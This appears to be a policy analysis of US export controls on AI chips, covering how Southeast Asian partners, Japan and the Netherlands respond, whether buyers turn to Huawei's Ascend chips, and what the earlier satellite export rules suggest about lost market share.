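The friendly statements came after a dispute over the Megaspeed investigation. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. The complaint was mainly about a different case involving the American server company Supermicro.

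Teo gave more detail in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 and learned of BIS's interest only around June, when BIS wanted to inspect the company. Teo also said that Singapore got very little information from Supermicro and told American officials so.

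She declined to speculate about why American agencies had held back, and noted that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for doing so. The American agencies may have been protecting a criminal case. Still, BIS considers coordination on enforcement in its license reviews for the five countries, and Singapore can fairly say that this coordination also depends on what Washington shares.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data centers there must follow the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). HeadTopics adds that Malaysia will ask Washington to clarify the licensing process and the rules on serving outside customers, and will then inform its 117 approved data center projects. But Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had illegally reexported chips.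 He wanted names and shipping documents before acting, because "we cannot simply accuse."

Telling companies to comply commits Malaysia to less than promising that its officers will enforce American rules. Malaysia had gone further in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship American AI chips. The ministry acted after press reports that the Trump administration was drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand. This is the clearest case of a partner changing its own policy, and the threat of a country control seems to have prompted it. BIS still put Malaysia on its list 16 months later.

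BIS may have had good grounds, given the gap in customs records of servers going from Malaysia to China, though much of that trade came before the permit requirement. If BIS wants other governments to adopt similar permits, it would help to say whether Malaysia's worked.

Thailand and Indonesia also avoided a confrontation. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a hub for sending chips on to China and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effects. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) also reports that Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found server racks missing their processors. So Indonesia, like Singapore, had helped American investigators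 before BIS added it to the list.

That record makes the last part of the rule harder to interpret. BIS threatened to penalize countries that "tolerate evasion," but its summary of the rule does not define tolerance. An American official could choose to treat Wong's position that Singapore does not enforce foreign controls as tolerance, or Malaysia's insistence on evidence first. Singapore has the most formal status to lose, since its place in A:6 makes it simpler for sellers to ship it some other sensitive goods. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are in neither A:5 nor A:6, so import restrictions would probably worry them more.

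The region has not chosen sides between the United States and China. The same day he offered to help with American checks, Wong said ASEAN had accepted China's proposal to make 2027 a year of cooperation on AI, with possible projects in self-driving vehicles and manufacturing. Such agreements usually take time to arrange, so this one was probably not a response to the rule. Singapore evidently sees no conflict between helping American inspectors and working with China on uses of AI.

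### Japan, the Netherlands and chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands and Japan, the partners with the most leverage over Washington, have had the least to complain about. Keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China achieves much less if Chinese companies can make equally good ones, which requires foreign machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment.

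The Netherlands and Japan both restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. According to CSIS, the Netherlands used a provision of EU law that lets member states control additional goods for public security, while Japan added 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade law. Because these are national decisions, either government can reverse them or enforce them less strictly. Chinese officials have also threatened countries that cooperate with the American controls. After the US issued its October 2022 rules, a US official conceded to Reuters that they would become less effective over time if other countries did not join.

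Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that if Washington limited chip supplies to Japan and the Netherlands, the worst case would be the two countries lifting their existing restrictions. Short of that, they might refuse to ban more equipment sales or to limit servicing of machines already in China. BIS could try to use the foreign direct product rule to control the foreign machines itself, but the two researchers thought using that power broadly would be diplomatically and strategically risky.

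The US government seems to have considered its partners' leverage over chipmaking when it drew the tiers. CSIS names the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as controlling key steps in the AI chip supply chain, and all five were among the Diffusion Rule's 18 favored partners. The list left out Poland and the Baltic states, which have no comparable leverage. But leverage can't be the whole explanation, because the list also included Norway and New Zealand.

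The prediction about Japan and the Netherlands has not really been tested, because locally owned buyers in both countries needed no license before the Diffusion Rule, would have needed none under it, and need none now. The Dutch government announced wider controls on chipmaking equipment two days after BIS announced the Diffusion Rule. This shows that cooperation was continuing at the time, but not what the Dutch would have done if they had been placed in the middle tier. The draft rule of March 2026 would have been a better test, since it would have covered sales to Tokyo and Amsterdam, but the Commerce Department withdrew it.

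A smaller test may come in February 2027. Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider far exceeds the Remote Access Rule's limit. If the provider was already supplying Tencent when BIS published the rule, it has until February 17 to get a license. If BIS denies the license, a Japanese company will lose a large contract because of an American rule, and Japan's government will have a specific grievance to raise when Washington next asks it to tighten equipment controls.

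## Whether partners turn to other suppliers

A buyer who dislikes American licensing can look for chips that Washington does not control. Critics of case-by-case licensing think more buyers will do this the longer the uncertainty lasts. They argue that a buyer can't tell whether or when a license will come, but needs to know because it has borrowed money to build a data center and has to fill it. They also argue that another supplier can deliver chips that are good enough, and that switching costs less than waiting.

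The first step is true for locally owned companies in Saudi Arabia and, since November 2026, in Malaysia and Singapore. The second is only partly true. Buyers want certainty, but they seem to want Nvidia's chips more. G42 removed its Huawei equipment to qualify for American chips, then waited a year for the first announced delivery to the UAE. Most of the disagreement is about the last two steps.

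### What an unhappy buyer can do

| Response | Does it escape US control? | Example | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy Chinese chips | Partly; Washington threatens penalties over some of them | Malaysia, Egypt | Plans and bids, with no confirmed large delivery |
| Design chips at home | Usually not, because the factories use American technology | India, the EU | Years from replacing Nvidia |
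| Rent from American cloud companies | No | Malaysia | Growing |
| Comply and wait | No | UAE, Singapore | Chips for the UAE; talks for Singapore |

The obvious first alternatives for an unhappy Nvidia customer are its American competitors, AMD and Qualcomm. Switching to them can help with prices or shortages, but not with licenses. BIS's performance limits apply to every brand, so a Saudi company that switches from Nvidia to an AMD chip above the limits files the same license application. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business newsletter, makes the same point about the Gulf.

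An analyst at RHB Investment Bank expected cloud companies in Malaysia to start buying from several chip suppliers after the November rule (The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*). If those suppliers are all American, Nvidia would lose some sales without any loss of US control.

Renting is the easiest response, and the November rule encourages it. Microsoft can ship Nvidia servers to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, and a Malaysian bank can rent them the same day. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank told The Straits Times that they expect demand in Malaysia to shift toward American customers and operators without Chinese ties. Malaysian companies that wanted to own data centers lose out, but American companies supply more of the country's computing. A property consultant says in the newspaper's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*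 that investors in Johor, the main data center hub, have become more selective but have not left.

### What Huawei can make and sell

Buyers that want to leave American suppliers altogether will probably approach Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their combined rated computing power equals that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. The table compares this output with some large and small orders.

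| | Chips | Computing power in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's output, 2026 | 5.9 million | 23 million |
| Reported UAE allowance, one year | 500,000 | About 1.9 million |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| G42's license, November 2025 | 35,000 | About 135,000 |
| Huawei's bid in Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 | About 1,000 |

The UAE figure assumes that all 500,000 chips are GB300s and uses Harithas's conversion. On that basis, Huawei would need more than two years of its entire output to replace one year of the allowance. It would need about two months of output to replace the much smaller order that G42 got.

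In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire similarly calculated that 35,000 GB300s equaled half of the computing power Huawei produced in 2025, based on an estimate of 400,000 Huawei chips. Epoch AI has since put the number at 800,000, which would lower the share to about a quarter. His conclusion still holds, because China has little reason to send scarce chips abroad.

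In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand in China and had no plans for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He said it supplies limited volumes to a few countries with strong demand, which he did not name. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei has raised that chip's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek's planned installation equals at least about half of the 320,000 or so 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

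Before Xu spoke, there was hardly any sign of exports. An April methodology note by Epoch AI (2026) assigns every Ascend chip to Chinese customers, for lack of evidence of significant sales elsewhere. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell the chips abroad without completing a deal. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand chips, all of its second-best model because it could not make enough of the best one.

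The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Other forecasts look better for Huawei. DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese research firm, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips this year, about 13% of the world total. Its forecast is higher mostly because it includes every Chinese vendor and counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. Forkast reports that Bernstein Research expects China's production capacity to exceed domestic demand by 2028, which is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast. If so, Huawei would have chips to spare within about two years. This year's price increase points to a shortage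 now, but it is weak evidence about 2028.

Comparisons with Nvidia can also mislead, because a partner government that wants 20,000 chips only needs Huawei to have that many to sell, even if Huawei can't match Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, far behind Nvidia but at least six times the UAE's reported yearly allowance. McGuire's argument holds for this year and probably next, but it is weaker for a data center that will buy its second generation of chips in 2030.

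### Leaving Nvidia's software, and the American warning

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100 and similar memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the memory and the processor. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips are tied on memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters a lot for running a finished model and less for training one, so the Huawei chip is a reasonable purchase for some jobs but a poor one for others. Doing the same work also takes many more Ascend chips, which raises the electricity bill.

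Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's collection of programming tools and libraries. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. A company that switches to Huawei has to rebuild its applications, retrain its staff and find out which of its programs run slowly on the new chips. Harithas expected these costs to become prohibitive for customers already established with American cloud companies.

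DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, is tuned for Ascend, and DeepSeek runs it on Huawei hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips but rely more on domestic chips to run their models.

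A ministry that wants to run V4 to answer citizens' questions would therefore find much of the conversion already done, while a university lab with ten years of CUDA code would still have most of it to do. Government projects that keep data in the country tend to be more like the ministry's, which may be why Huawei's prospective foreign customers are mostly governments.

Buyers of Ascend chips also face a legal risk. On May 13, 2025, the day it set aside the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance about advanced Chinese chips that named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS argued that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology without the required license. US rules forbid anyone to deal in goods involved in a violation, so buying, selling, financing or using the chips could bring penalties. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US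 rules, but soon softened this to a warning about the risk of using them.

The warning is credible for the 910C. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside the finished chips, in 2023 and 2024. BIS did not name the newer 950, which was not yet on sale, but the same reasoning might apply if the Chinese factory that makes it uses American machines. A country that turns to Huawei to avoid uncertain American decisions would still not know whether BIS will act. A company that also buys Nvidia chips has more to lose if BIS does.

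### Malaysia and Egypt

Six days after BIS issued the guidance, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first outside China to run Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale. A local company, Skyvast, was to deploy 3,000 units by 2026. David Sacks cited the plan as proof that China was already exporting its AI technology. Within about a day, Teo's office withdrew the remarks on Huawei without explanation. Malaysia's trade ministry described the project as private, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

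Malaysia considered Huawei chips again in 2026. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg story from September, the government was leaning toward the 910C, the chip the US had warned about, for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) system to hold national data. It would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. At $20,000 each, the assumed price of a 950DT, the budget would buy fewer than 25,000 chips, or under 2% of Huawei's output this year. Huawei could probably fill such an order if Beijing wanted the publicity.

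The United States responded on November 18, when the U.S. and Malaysian governments announced that it would offer $50 million toward the same project and that American companies might take part (The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*). Malaysia kept control of design and procurement, so it can still choose Huawei.

Huawei offered Egypt's government 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training and 600 chips, possibly older ones, for running models. The whole order would equal a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. Stan reports that the State Department tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo. In Latin America, Huawei was only considering Ascend sales in June, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

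These cases fit the licensing argument less well than they appear to. Egypt is in D:4 and has needed licenses since 2023, but Malaysian buyers could get Nvidia chips without a license in both May 2025 and September 2026. Press reports of draft controls gave them reason to worry about future access. Still, the government said it wanted the system to protect data from foreign laws, which is a reason to avoid American suppliers even if their chips are always available.

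Both governments may also have been bargaining. Showing interest in Huawei got Malaysia an offer of $50 million and Egypt the attention of three American companies. Other governments can see this, so more announcements about Huawei would not necessarily mean more sales.

No buyer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia had publicly confirmed an Ascend purchase by September 2026, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia had received American chips. Saudi Arabia may have more reason than the UAE to seek other suppliers. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi license "may be ephemeral" compared with the UAE's place in A:5. Saudi Arabia also already has ties to Huawei, whose cloud business has operated there since 2023.

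### Chips designed at home

India's government said in early 2025 that it wanted an Indian-designed AI chip within three to five years. Meanwhile, it has subsidized access to tens of thousands of mostly American chips. The same year, the EU began a €240 million project called DARE to develop processors and AI chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design that no company owns, but Europe's largest new supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

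The Gulf states have mostly invested in American AI rather than turn to other suppliers. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Core42 is expanding a data center in New York. Soliman told the newsletter that the region will gain independence over time by becoming part of America's computing network. Relying on that network seems at odds with independence, but joining it does give American companies a reason to lobby for the Gulf's access to chips.

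Designing its own chips does not free a country from American control. A chip that competes with Nvidia's needs an advanced factory, which in practice means TSMC or Samsung, so an Indian or European designer would still face BIS's rules on approved designers. A national program does offer cheaper, specialized chips for narrow tasks, some local expertise, and a stronger negotiating position.

### What happened with satellites

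American satellite makers faced a similar situation a generation ago. After rockets carrying American satellites failed in China in 1995 and 1996, the satellites' makers, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers work out why. Congress concluded that the advice could improve Chinese missiles. Effective March 1999, it moved commercial communications satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter weapons rules, known as ITAR. Even British and Canadian customers then had to wait for a weapons license, and a European satellite containing one controlled American part also needed the State Department's permission.

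The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded to American export controls by building "ITAR-free" satellites without controlled American parts. One of the first, China's Chinasat 6B, launched on a Chinese rocket in 2007.

American companies lost a lot of business in these years, though estimates differ. By one widely repeated count, their share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% before 1999 to about 50% by the mid-2000s. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted looser rules, measured exports instead and reported a fall from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. That period starts four years before the rules changed, so the fall may partly reflect other causes.

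People still dispute how much of the decline came from ITAR. European manufacturers had been merging and improving, and orders fell everywhere after the telecom boom ended around 2001. The world also buys only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can shift market shares considerably. But customers complained specifically about American paperwork, and a European company paid to design out the American parts, which it probably would not have done without the rules.

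The ITAR-free satellite is weaker evidence against slow licensing than people often assume. Its customers were mostly Chinese operators and others who wanted cheap Chinese launches. American policy effectively barred those launches, so faster licensing would not have won these customers back. Thales Alenia abandoned the satellite in 2013 after American officials decided that some of its parts were controlled after all. The next year the United States returned most commercial satellites to Commerce Department control.

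Switching should be slower for AI chips than it was for satellites, because European satellite makers were already good when the rules changed, while no supplier outside the United States is close to Nvidia today. But the satellite case shows that a modest supplier can gain from years of customer frustration, and that Washington can take 15 years to undo a rule that both industry and allies dislike.

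### Whether ad hoc licensing is to blame

The best-known warnings about lost customers concerned published rules. In January 2025 Nvidia said the Diffusion Rule's country caps would push the world toward alternative technologies. Writing about the same rule, Harithas warned of a "Third Way," in which middle-tier countries together build a modest set of AI technology of their own. He did not expect them to match Nvidia, but thought they might pool money for specialized chips, perhaps based on RISC-V, and use open models, many of them Chinese. He thought American control would last only while complying cost less than switching, alternatives stayed too inefficient, and China's AI technology developed more slowly than Washington expected.

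Almost two years later, there is little sign of the bloc. The countries he had in mind have mostly negotiated separately, and the UAE and India have little reason to share a chip program when each has its own arrangement with Washington. BIS dropped the caps after four months, so this is only a partial test. His point about open models has held up better. DeepSeek's V4 is free to download, and a country that builds on it is one step closer to using hardware tuned for it.

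ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors the technology industry, does blame inconsistency. Its *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that repeated reversals, including the one on Nvidia's H20, left chip companies without a predictable policy to plan around. ITIF also thinks restrictions themselves help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected market, so it wants US companies to sell more chips to China to keep Huawei small. McGuire, by contrast, thinks that if Chinese companies could buy millions of H200s, Huawei would have chips left over to export.

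China is the clearest case of a country switching suppliers. Nvidia says its share of the Chinese market has fallen from dominant to almost nothing, even though Washington reopened sales of the H20 and then the H200. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Huawei's Xu said China could not let others decide whether to sell it chips, which is nearly the critics' argument. But China also faced a ban on the best chips and has a government that wants self-sufficiency, so it's hard to say how much Washington's reversals added to the switch. Neither condition applies to Malaysia or Saudi Arabia.

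My best reading of these cases would put most of the blame on restriction and dependence, and a smaller share on the licensing method.
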